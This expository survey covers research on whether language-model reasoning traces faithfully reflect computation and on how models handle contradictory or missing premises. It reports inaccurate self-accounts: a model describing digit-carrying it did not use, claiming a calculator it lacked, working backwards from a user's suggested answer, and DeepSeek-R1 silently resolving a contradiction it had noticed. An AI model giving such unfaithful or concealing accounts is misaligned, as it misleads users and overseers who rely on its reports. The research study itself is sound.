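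This example often appears in arguments about reasoning traces, including that of Barez and colleagues, but the model described its method after answering, so the answer could not have depended on the description. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later passes could have read the 5 and the 1 and used them. If they had, carrying would have been a true account of how the written digits led to 95, although the model might still have looked up 6 + 9. The model could also have found 95 by the two paths and written the digits anyway. We can't tell from the addition case which would happen. It does show that a model can fluently describe a method it did not use, so its answer to "how did you get that?" is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

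In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves agree with what they do. For example, a model might predict how its output will change if someone alters its hidden states, and researchers can then check the prediction. This training would link the two processes that Lindsey and colleagues describe as separate, but only for the kinds of description it checks.

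### Written steps that matched and steps worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced steps that the model wrote before its answer. In one problem it had to find √0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, which matched the written step.

Another problem required cos(23423), which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The model seems to have guessed, because the graph contained no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one.

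In a third version, the user claimed to have calculated by hand that the answer was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 4/5 to reach that answer, and it wrote 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace consistently ended at the suggested number. With the square root, the model always reached the correct result, whatever the suggestion. The two traces look similar and both contain 0.8, but the model calculated it in one and worked backward from the user's answer to get it in the other.

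A step the model worked out backwards can still affect the answer, because a later pass may read the written 0.8 and multiply it by 5. Barez and colleagues first wrote that the intermediate steps in this example had little causal effect on the answer. Their 2026 revision says instead that the model worked backwards from the hint, which is closer to what the interventions showed.

These traces came from a few artificial prompts given to one model, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the user's answer. They show that both kinds of step exist, but not how common either is.

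Other experiments cover more traces but reveal less about each one. Zaman and Srivastava examined traces that omitted a hint. The method they used works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They trained the model to forget one written step, then asked the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, the step probably corresponds to something in the parameters that the model relied on. For one model with 3 billion parameters, at least half of the testable traces contained such a step, though this standard is lenient because one step is enough.

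Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from runs in which a model solved mathematics problems with a trace and inserted them into runs without one. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Both models are tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that prompting for steps can produce useful internal features, but not that the steps describe those features.

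### The argument that a trace is not an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* makes a more general case, which does not depend on how many mismatches researchers happen to find. In outline, the 2025 version argues as follows:

1. An explanation of an answer must report what caused it.
2. In a transformer, the causes are processes that run in parallel and are spread over many components.
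3. A trace is a short text that presents one line of reasoning, a step at a time.
4. So a trace is not an explanation of the answer.

There is fairly good evidence that several processes in a model can contribute to an answer in parallel. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the result, recognize an entry in the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division, all at once. If researchers block one of these routes, another can take over. Barez and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the evidence came mainly from smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, but Lindsey and colleagues also found parallel mechanisms in a commercial model, in almost every prompt they examined.

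Much of a model's parallel work happens within a single forward pass, but the passes run one after another, and a long calculation has to go through the written tokens. The model's computation is therefore closer to a serial text than it looks. A trace may give a good account of the order in which the model used a hundred results like "6 + 9 = 15", even if it explains poorly how the model produced each one.

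The premise about reporting causes is the weakest. If an explanation must report every cause, the conclusion follows, because no short text can do that. But this standard would also rule out nearly all ordinary explanations, such as "the water boiled because the stove was on," which is true even though it doesn't describe the molecules. If an explanation need only report the important causes, parallel computation doesn't show that a trace fails to report them.

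The paper's practical warning doesn't depend on this premise. For the revised version, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, published in 2024 and 2025. It judged that 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of 35 on medical AI, relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation to support their method or a safety claim. These figures are estimates because a language model made the judgments. But designers who diagnose a medical system's errors by reading its traces need some evidence that the traces are accurate.

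### Whether an explanation can be true at a coarser level

Causal abstraction gives an exact test of whether a simple description of a computation is a correct abstraction of it. Each item in the description must correspond to something in the hidden states, and changing that something must have the effect the description predicts. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" passes this test in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the description is short and serial while the computation involves many features and a parallel shortcut. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California makes it answer Sacramento, as the description implies.

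The test also shows why the model's description of itself as carrying digits is wrong. Suppose someone replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 1 and left the size estimate alone. If the model carried digits, the last digit would become 2 and there would be nothing to carry, so the answer would be 82. With the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found, the size estimate would still be about 92 and the last digit would be 2, so the answer should be 92. The two descriptions are equally coarse, but the model's own description predicts the wrong answer.

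The revised paper by Barez and colleagues incorporates this reply into its definition, so an explanation now counts as faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation, even if it leaves things out. This definition is better, but under it parallel computation alone no longer proves that a trace can't be an explanation. Whether a particular trace is faithful has to be tested empirically.

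The revision also sorts failures by how much a reader can still learn from the trace. It calls traces that rationalize a biased answer actively misleading, and traces with silently corrected errors partially useful. It describes traces that omit an internal shortcut as incomplete but not false, and places the addition case in this group. That seems too generous, because besides omitting the two paths, the model described carrying, which the researchers found no sign of.

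### The trace as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that treating a trace as a report is a misunderstanding. They imagine a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The words only have to help in the next interval, so the person might write down a result without the mental work behind it, or use a private code.

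On this view, a trace is the state of a computation, meaning the information that it needs in order to continue. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. To get the next number, a program multiplies the list by its own reverse, item by item, and adds the products:

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The program needs every number on the list, but the list doesn't show the rule. A different program could write only every second number and recompute the others each time. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, so that its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader who took the 12 at face value wouldn't realize that it stands for 2.

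The whiteboard view explains well how an answer can depend entirely on a trace that doesn't describe the method. But working memory can also contain accurate results. If the program reads "14" as fourteen, the list accurately records a value that the program computed and used, and a reader could learn a good deal from a similar list written by a language model. Private codes are possible, but the paraphrase tests by Lanham and colleagues and by Anthropic found no sign of them. Levy and colleagues take it as established that traces are not faithful explanations, which is too strong given the step with √0.64. They leave open whether language could serve as both state and explanation.

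They also say that only the tokens persist from one pass to the next, since a program can recompute any stored hidden state from the text. This is true of an ordinary transformer, but not of one that feeds back continuous thoughts. But the recomputed states can contain information that no reader would find in the text. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and changing them there changed that line's last word.

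### Labeling single traces

Someone who relies on a particular answer needs to know whether its trace is faithful, not just how faithful traces are in general. *FaithCoT-Bench* provides over 1,000 individually labeled traces for testing programs designed to detect unfaithful ones. The traces come from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cover logic, factual questions, algebra and biology.

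Two experts labeled each trace independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They looked for steps made up to justify an answer already chosen and steps without a real connection to the question or the answer. They divided these faults into eight visible signs. Skipped steps were the most common, at 24% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. These values are high partly because the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

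The counts by answer and label were:

| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the traces with correct answers received the unfaithful label, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. (*FaithCoT-Bench* says that the three groups other than the largest make up nearly 40% of the total, but these counts give 49%.)

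Nobody examined the models' hidden states to produce these labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that it has no direct ground truth, because it treats a model's internal reasoning as unobservable. It relies on visible signs instead, which can flag a faithful trace or miss an unfaithful one. "Ana holds a permit, so she has a receipt" skips the step about the fee, but it could be an accurate record if the model made that inference in a single pass. The permit trace that hid pattern matching has no visible fault, so it would probably pass.

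The two experts' high agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but those criteria may not track the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can judge only plausibility applies here. The higher rate among wrong answers may also mean that the labels partly measure bad reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin's labels rest on stronger evidence, because they compared the model's answers with and without a hint, but the labels cover only that hint's influence. Circuit tracing could provide stronger evidence about individual traces, but it currently works for only a minority of prompts.

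## Consistency: what contradictory premises entail and whether models detect them

Adding "Ana did not pay the fee" to the permit question leaves both steps of the original trace valid. But even if a model bases its answer on those steps and reports its computation accurately, it has no good reason to answer yes. Checking the trace line by line won't reveal the problem, because the fault is in the premises.

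### Missing, false and contradictory premises

A premise is missing when the answer depends on something the problem leaves out. Without the rule about receipts, nothing would determine whether Ana has one. A false premise doesn't match the facts. If the office stopped giving receipts last year, "yes" still follows validly but is wrong, and a reader needs outside information to find that out. When premises contradict each other, at least one must be false. A reader can discover the contradiction from the text alone, but can't tell by logic alone which one is false.

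In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) edited US tax cases to remove facts or introduce contradictions. In one case, Alice earned $39,212, and she and her husband Bob file separately. To remove a fact, they replaced the amount with a statement that Alice had income, which leaves too little information to compute the tax. To introduce a contradiction, they kept the amount and added a statement that the couple file jointly, so the case gives two filing statuses that can't both be true.

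A reader can find the filing conflict by comparing two sentences, but finding the permit conflict takes an inference. Other conflicts depend on facts the text doesn't give. "Has a child" and "has no dependents" can both be true of one person, even though they seem to conflict, because US tax law counts a child as a dependent only if the child passes tests of age, residency and support. Sadowski and Chudziak call such a conflict defeasible, meaning that further facts could remove it.

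### Why contradictory premises entail everything

*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) defines entailment in terms of satisfiability, which is another name for consistency. A set of statements entails a conclusion if adding the conclusion's negation makes the set unsatisfiable. The three original permit premises entail that Ana has a receipt because they cannot all be true if she has no receipt.

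With "Ana did not pay the fee" among the premises, the set is unsatisfiable before anyone adds anything, and adding another statement can't repair it. By the definition, the premises therefore entail every statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A short derivation shows how it works:

1. Ana paid the fee. (She holds a permit, and every permit holder paid.)
2. Ana has a receipt. (Everyone who paid has one.)
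3. Ana paid the fee or she has no receipt. (Line 1 is enough, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. Ana did not pay the fee. (This is the added premise.)
5. Ana has no receipt. (Line 4 rules out the first part of line 3.)

Every line is a premise or follows validly from earlier lines, but lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. If we replaced "she has no receipt" in line 3 with "the moon is made of cheese", the same steps would prove that the moon is made of cheese. A grader who checked only whether each step follows would have to accept both a trace that concludes "yes" and a trace that concludes "no".

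The definition also provides a test for contradictory premises, because only an inconsistent set entails both a statement and its negation. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model that calls a solver and treats the entailment of both as a sign that the premises conflict.

### Repairing the permit problem

A person who noticed the conflict would probably ask which premise is wrong. Dropping any one of the three that clash restores consistency, but the answer about the receipt depends on which one goes:

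| Dropped premise | What may have happened | Does Ana have a receipt? |
|---|---|---|
| Every permit holder paid the fee | The office excused Ana | Not determined |
| Ana holds a permit | The permit record is wrong | Not determined |
| Ana did not pay the fee | The payment record is wrong | Yes |

The answer is undetermined in two of the repairs because the rule about receipts covers only people who paid, so someone who didn't pay may or may not have a receipt.

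"Receipt" follows in one repair and "no receipt" in none. A bold reasoner might answer yes because no repair contradicts it. But that assumes the statement about Ana not paying is the false one, which nothing in the problem supports. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows in every repair, so here it abstains, meaning it declines to give the requested answer because the premises do not support one.

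A cautious reasoner can still answer some questions. Suppose we add the premise that Ben paid the fee. He has a receipt under all three repairs, so the conflict about Ana doesn't affect him. If we add only that Ben holds a permit, the answer depends on how we repair the fee rule. Dropping the whole rule leaves open whether he paid, but making an exception for Ana alone still lets us infer that he did.

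Another response is to adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. Fussner (2025) surveys several, including the Logic of Paradox, in which a statement can be true, false or both. A conclusion follows if it is at least true (true or both) whenever all the premises are. If the receipt rule means "everyone either did not pay or has a receipt" and "Ana paid" is both true and false, all the premises can be at least true whether or not Ana has a receipt, so neither "receipt" nor "no receipt" follows. In Johansson's minimal logic, also in the survey, a contradiction entails the negation of every statement. "Receipt" and "no receipt" both still follow, but "the moon is made of cheese" doesn't. Adopting a paraconsistent logic therefore prevents the explosion but doesn't settle what to answer about Ana.

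### Long chains, irrelevant rules and a denied fact

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, compared how models handle contradictions with how they handle long arguments and irrelevant information. They tested sixteen open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. Nine were reasoning models. The other seven were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, which the researchers expected to give short, direct answers.

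The prompts consisted of "if … then" rules about randomly named symbols. Each prompt called the model a "flawless logical reasoning engine" and asked for one word: True, False or Indeterminate. The benchmark had three parts:

- **Long chains:** The rules lead from X₀ to X₁, from X₁ to X₂ and so on. Given that X₀ holds, is the last symbol true? The chains had 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 rules.
- **Irrelevant rules:** The chain had four rules, and between 1 and 128 other rules about unrelated symbols surrounded it.
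- **Contradiction:** The chain had five rules, with at least one irrelevant rule and a premise that X₂ is false. The question was whether X₅ is true.

The denial concerned X₂ rather than X₅ so that a model could not find the conflict just by comparing the question with the premises. It first had to infer X₂ from X₀, much as we have to infer that Ana paid. As in Ana's case, we can restore consistency by dropping any one of several premises, here the fact X₀, either of the first two rules, or the denial of X₂. X₅ follows only if we drop the denial. The benchmark counted "Indeterminate" as correct.

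All seven instruction-tuned models answered every 128-rule chain correctly, and the reasoning models scored between 70% and 100%. Irrelevant rules lowered most models' scores only slightly until there were more than 32. DeepSeek-R1 14B had the lowest score, 65%, with 64 irrelevant rules.

Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave the expected answer on contradictions, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, gave it once in 320 prompts. The reasoning models did better, as the table shows. The last column includes a 95% interval, roughly the range of true success rates that would fit the result.

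| Reasoning model | Denial first | Denial last | All contradiction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 75% | 70% | 72.5% (57–84%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% | 72.5% (57–84%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, smaller computer | 71.4% | – | 71.4% (36–92%) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% | 67.5% (52–80%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% | 62.5% (47–76%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | – | – | 52.5% (38–67%) |
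| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger computer | – | – | 47.5% (33–63%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% | 42.5% (29–58%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% | 7.5% (3–20%) |

Most of these rows are based on only 40 prompts, so the order of the models near the top means little. Phi-4-reasoning-plus appears twice, apparently because Islam and colleagues ran the same model on two computers. On the smaller one, only seven prompts produced a usable result.

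Four of the small reasoning models gave the expected answer more often when the denial came last, close to the question. DeepSeek-R1 14B and the larger Phi-4 run did better when it came first, and the order hardly mattered for gpt-oss. A general preference for recent information can't explain all of these results.

Nearly all the contradiction results come from prompts with only one irrelevant rule. To save computing time, Islam and colleagues stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%, which happened at the first contradiction test. They ran only the two largest instruction-tuned models through all 128 irrelevant rules.

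### A model that always answers "True"

Gemma 3 27B scored 100%, 100% and 0% on the three parts of the benchmark. A program that always printed "True" would get the same scores, because "True" was the only correct answer in the tests with long chains and irrelevant rules. So Gemma's scores can't show that it followed 128 rules, or support Islam and colleagues' conclusion that contradictions cause these models far more trouble than long chains do.

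Some of the instruction-tuned models did not always answer "True". Phi-4-mini scored 80% with 128 irrelevant rules, so it gave another response on a fifth of those prompts. A weaker tendency toward "True" could still have raised scores on the consistent problems and lowered them on the contradictions.

The better reasoning models did not simply give the same answer regardless of the premises. gpt-oss almost always answered "True" when the premises were consistent and answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of cases when they weren't, so the denial of X₂ must have affected its answers. This doesn't show that the model detected a contradiction, because it could have accepted that X₂ is false, found that the chain no longer reached X₅, and answered "Indeterminate" for lack of information. Similarly, someone could read "Ana did not pay" and say that they can't tell whether she has a receipt, without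 noticing that the other premises imply that she did pay.

Treating "Indeterminate" as the correct answer is also a convention, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. In classical logic, the premises entail both "X₅ is true" and "X₅ is false". The prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an option but didn't instruct models to use it for conflicting premises, so a model might reasonably have reserved it for questions with too little information. A model might also have noticed the conflict and answered "True" anyway, but the scores depend only on the final word, so they can't show this.

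Instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, while most reasoning models could write up to 8,192. A model should be able to detect a conflict two inferences deep in a single forward pass, but the longer trace gave reasoning models more chances to find it.

Consistent problems with other correct answers would help separate these explanations. If a researcher removed one rule from the chain, the correct answer would be "Indeterminate" without any contradiction, and a model that always answered "True" would fail. Offering "Contradictory" as a fourth answer would show whether a model distinguishes missing information from conflicting information. Islam and colleagues recommend balancing the correct answers and varying the wording of the prompt. They tested no frontier model, so their results don't show how the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

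### Logic inertia

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, found a similar collapse in a benchmark where "True" was not always the right answer. They use the term "logic inertia" for a model's tendency to continue a familiar line of deduction even when the premises no longer support it. Each problem contains facts, rules and several yes-or-no questions. They made controlled changes to the problems and tested the small models Qwen2, TinyLlama and BERT. BERT is an older model that classifies text and does not write it.

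| Change to the problem | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed a redundant rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed an essential rule | 29.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Added a contradictory fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a sample of 61 questions from the unchanged problems, 29 had the answer True and 32 had the answer False, so a model could not score 100% by always giving the same answer. That makes the perfect scores on consistent problems much more informative than those in Islam and colleagues' benchmark. The low scores after an essential rule was removed suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to contradictions. The models seem to have answered as though the rule were still there.

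The zeros need more careful interpretation because they depend on a convention and on strict scoring. When premises conflict, Bao and colleagues count "False" as the correct answer to every question. In the permit problem, the correct answer would be "False" for "Ana has a receipt", for "Ana has no receipt", and even for "Ana holds a permit", which is one of the premises. A model that has learned to derive answers from premises would not obviously follow this rule.

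The small models also had to answer every question about a problem correctly to get any credit for it. Suppose each problem has four questions, and without the contradiction one answer would be True and three would be False. A model that ignores the contradiction would get three of the four right by this convention, so it would score 75% per question but 0% per problem.

For this reason, the small models' zeros aren't comparable with the 56.0% that Bao and colleagues report for GPT-4o, which is the share of 800 individual questions it answered correctly. That score could include many correct answers that had nothing to do with detecting a conflict, although Bao and colleagues interpret it as the share of contradictions GPT-4o handled correctly. In a sample of 42 questions from the contradictory problems, 30 would have had the answer False even without the contradiction, so a model that ignored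 every conflict and made no other mistake would score 71% on that sample. The sample is small and may not be typical.

Bao and colleagues also mention a problem on which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models all failed. In their summary, Anne is green or blue, and either color implies that she is cold. Anyone cold is rough, anyone young is cold and nice, and Anne is either not cold or not nice. Some of the models reported that the premises were inconsistent, but the premises as summarized are consistent, because Anne can be cold, rough and not nice. The published solution also treats it as undetermined whether Anne is young. But Anne is cold, so she must not be nice, and she therefore can't be young. Because the solution is doubtful, the five failures are poor evidence that leading models can't reason about conflicts.

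### Training a model to check its premises first

Small models can learn to check for contradictions. Bao and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, to begin every trace by verifying the facts. The training favored traces that stopped at a contradiction over traces that continued deducing. A later stage rewarded the models when their answers matched those of a program that applies the rules mechanically. After training, both models scored 100% on contradictions.

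An intermediate stage trained the models to treat logically equivalent rules alike, such as "if Ana holds a permit, she paid" and "if Ana did not pay, she holds no permit". The smaller model became much better at handling rewordings, but its accuracy on contradictions fell from 100% to 34.4%. Bao and colleagues suggest that the training discouraged any change in the model's output when the rules changed, even when the answer should have changed. The final stage brought accuracy on contradictions back to 100%.

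Both training and test problems came from the same basic template, so the perfect scores show mainly that the models had learned this task and its convention. Bao and colleagues also tested an even smaller model on ordinary English from the MNLI dataset, where its score rose from 34.1% to 89.4%. However, they used only contradictory sentence pairs, so a model that reported a contradiction every time would have scored 100%.

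### Conflicting directions on a map

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of contradictory directions between places on an imaginary map and asked where one place lay relative to another. They instructed the models to output "INCONSISTENT" if they found a contradiction.

Such conflicts can involve many premises at once. Suppose B is three units east of A, C is two units east of B, and C is four units east of A. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three, because the first two put C five units east of A. With twenty places, a model may have to add up many distances to find the conflict.

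o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, flagged 99% of the cases, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 58% and GPT-4o flagged 15%. Lin and colleagues also gave the models consistent directions between successive places. The middle column shows how often each model then got the east–west relation wrong:

| Model | Errors on consistent directions | Contradictory cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 99.0% |
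| o1-mini | 6.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.2% | 9.5% |

The models that flagged most contradictions were also the ones that could combine the directions correctly when there was no contradiction. GPT-4o may have missed conflicts because it couldn't keep track of the places, not because it tended to ignore contradictions. The error rates measure this ability imperfectly, since some exceed the 50% that guessing would produce. A model that consistently confused east with west would get every relation wrong but could still detect that the distances are inconsistent.

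Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test. A model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%, so o4-mini's 99% would be stronger evidence if they had also used the same prompt with consistent directions. o4-mini answered almost perfectly on consistent directions in another test, but the prompt in that test did not offer "INCONSISTENT" as an answer.

The 380 cases may also be less varied than they seem. Twenty places have 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so the questions may all have come from one contradictory list. If so, finding one conflict would have been enough for every question.

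### How the task changes the result

The three benchmarks differ in their models, puzzles and scoring as well as in the answers they accept, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax study isolates that effect better because it gave the same models the same cases with different tasks.

When asked to solve a case, a model could return a dollar amount or decline if the facts didn't determine the answer. Four of the six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right on about 90% or more of the unaltered cases. These four declined to answer only 0% to 15% of the contradictory cases. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they returned the amount that would have been correct without the added sentence.

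When asked in a separate request to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, without calculating the tax, the same models reported a contradiction in 75% to 83% of the contradictory cases. GPT-5 mini, for example, calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 despite the conflict about joint filing, but identified the conflict when asked to check the facts. Sadowski and Chudziak also found that the four models reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the unaltered cases, so a general tendency to report contradictions can't explain the improvement.

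So a model that rarely abstains may still be able to find the conflict. Explicitly asking models to check the premises would plausibly have raised some of the scores in Islam and colleagues' benchmark. But the request wouldn't help a model that can't make the necessary inference, and the smaller models there may have been unable to make it. The tax models returned only a number or a refusal, so we can't tell whether they noticed the contradictions while solving.

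The models usually abstained more often when a fact was missing than when facts contradicted each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained in 92.3% of the missing-fact cases and 4.6% of the contradictory ones, though for Qwen3.7-Plus the figures were only 27.4% and 14.8%. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a model has no value to use in a step when a fact is missing, but can choose between two values when facts contradict. This fits the permit problem, where a model can infer that Ana paid and carry on. But the missing facts were all numbers, such as incomes, and the contradictory ones were categories, such as filing status, which may account for part of the difference.

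Detection also depended on the kind of contradiction. When checking the facts, the four models reported 95% to 97% of the conflicts about filing status, but only 30% to 59% of the conflicts in which a taxpayer had a child and no dependents. The models may have been right not to report some of these, since a child who fails the tests of age, residency or support is not a dependent.

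## Noticing a contradiction and answering anyway

The models in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax study replied with only a number or a refusal, so their replies don't show whether they had noticed a contradiction before answering. Reasoning traces and longer replies can provide more evidence of this.

Suppose a model receives the permit question with the added premise "Ana did not pay the fee". It can notice the contradiction, for example by writing in its trace that every permit holder paid, so Ana must have paid too. It can also point out the contradiction in its reply, or withhold the answer about the receipt. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee that it will do another. A model might notice the contradiction and reply only "yes", or warn the user about it and still answer "yes". It might also refuse because the calculation looks too long, without noticing the contradiction.

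### Objecting unprompted and on request

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 15 models pointed out a flawed premise in a mathematics problem. Its test, Premise Critique Bench, has 1,200 base problems, ranging from GSM8K questions to hard competition problems. Each has a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check for errors. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each reply correctly identified the flaw.

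Half of the problems contain contradictory premises. Some contradictions are direct, as in a library problem where German books make up both 10% and 20% of the collection. Others, like the one about Ana, appear only after an inference. The remaining problems include a worked solution with a mistake, and the model has to continue the solution or answer a related question.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The lengths are averages for the easy problems only.

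| Model | Flaw stated, unprompted | Flaw stated, told to check | Tokens, sound problem | Tokens, flawed problem | Tokens, flawed and told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 | 560 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 | 444 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 | 1,786 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 414 | 669 | 494 |
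| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 331 | 782 | 664 |

Every model objected far more often when told to check, and o4-mini's rate rose from near zero to one of the highest. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a baseline for later tests and do not describe current systems.

The unprompted rates also understate how often models noticed direct contradictions. DeepSeek-V3 objected to more than 55% of them, while all the models did poorly when they had to continue a faulty solution. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell with difficulty, from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

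A reply can pass this test and still give an answer. In one reply to the library problem, the model points out that the two percentages conflict, assumes the later one is right, and answers 15 Spanish books. This counts as a success because the reply states the flaw, so the benchmark's scores can't show how often a model withholds an answer. The benchmark also doesn't count mistaken objections to the sound versions of the problems, so its scores wouldn't show whether the instruction to check leads to more of them.

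### How DeepSeek-R1 settled a contradiction

In one of the problems, Mariah knits with a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother knits with half a skein. A skein has 364 yards, so Mariah used 91 yards, but the problem also gives her amount as 182. The question is how much yarn they used altogether.

In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly went back to the wording, raised the possibility that the quarter was a distraction or a misprint, and wrote that the two statements contradict each other. It then concluded that it was probably supposed to ignore the fraction. In its reply, it wrote that Mariah used 182 yards, "which is half of a skein", and gave a total of 364, without mentioning that the user had said a quarter.

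Logic alone doesn't favor that choice. Dropping any one of three statements restores consistency, and each repair gives a different total:

| Statement dropped | Mariah | Grandmother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariah used 182 yards | 91 yards | 182 yards | 273 yards |
| Mariah used a quarter of a skein | 182 yards | 182 yards | 364 yards |
| A skein has 364 yards | 182 yards | 364 yards | 546 yards |

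The researchers had inserted the statement about 182 yards, so the answer to the original problem was 273. Someone who read only the reply would see a tidy calculation and have no reason to suspect that the model had chosen among three answers.

Li and colleagues suggest that o3-mini and o4-mini also recognize flaws without stating them, since both score low unprompted and high when told to check. But the models would get the same scores if they looked for flaws only when asked. The yarn trace is better evidence because the recognition appears in its text, though it is a single example.

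DeepSeek-R1's response lengths also fit this explanation. On easy problems, a flaw raised its average from 956 tokens to 2,590, but the average was only 1,014 when the prompt included an instruction to check for flaws. Much of the extra text may therefore have gone into deciding what to do about a flaw, which the instruction largely settles. The instruction shortened o3-mini's responses much less, so this may not hold for every model.

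### Missing premises and longer traces

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, found the same gap when a problem lacks information. They removed a number from GSM8K problems and had people filter out those still solvable, which left 582. They also wrote formulas with undefined variables and paired some stories with questions from other stories.

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete GSM8K problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones. GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens for either kind. Yet GPT-4o abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete problems, compared with 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

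To see whether the reasoning models had noticed the gap, Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps and had GPT-4o judge whether any step expressed doubt that the question was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its traces on the incomplete GSM8K problems, at about the second step on average. It then continued for dozens more steps, returning to the question, guessing at what the user meant and trying out assumptions.

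The 95.5% figure probably overstates how often DeepSeek-R1 recognized a flaw. Reasoning models often question themselves, and a passing "maybe something is missing" is weaker than a conclusion that the problem can't be solved. The rate of doubt on complete problems would show how much of it is habitual, but the main results don't include that rate. Even if half of the expressions of doubt were habitual, DeepSeek-R1 would still have recognized many more flaws than it acted on.

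Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7% of the incomplete GSM8K problems, slightly more than the best model without such training.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports their suggestion that models trained on another model's traces can also inherit its failure to stop. They trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. On GSM8K, the small model then wrote much longer responses, especially to incomplete problems, and abstained less often.

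*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes one remedy, a format called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first writes a verdict on whether the question is answerable, and if the verdict is no, it must stop and abstain. A model that follows the format can't recognize a missing premise in its verdict and then answer anyway. But some flaws appear only during the calculation, and a verdict at the start would miss those unless the model does much of the calculation first.

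### Impossible problems with solvable twins

A refusal is informative only if the model would have answered a sound version of the same question. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) therefore makes puzzles unanswerable by deleting one example from each and keeps the originals for comparison. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) formally states two goals for models answering questions about images, which are to answer correctly when the evidence is sufficient and to abstain when it is missing or contradictory. A model that refused every question would meet the second goal but not the first.

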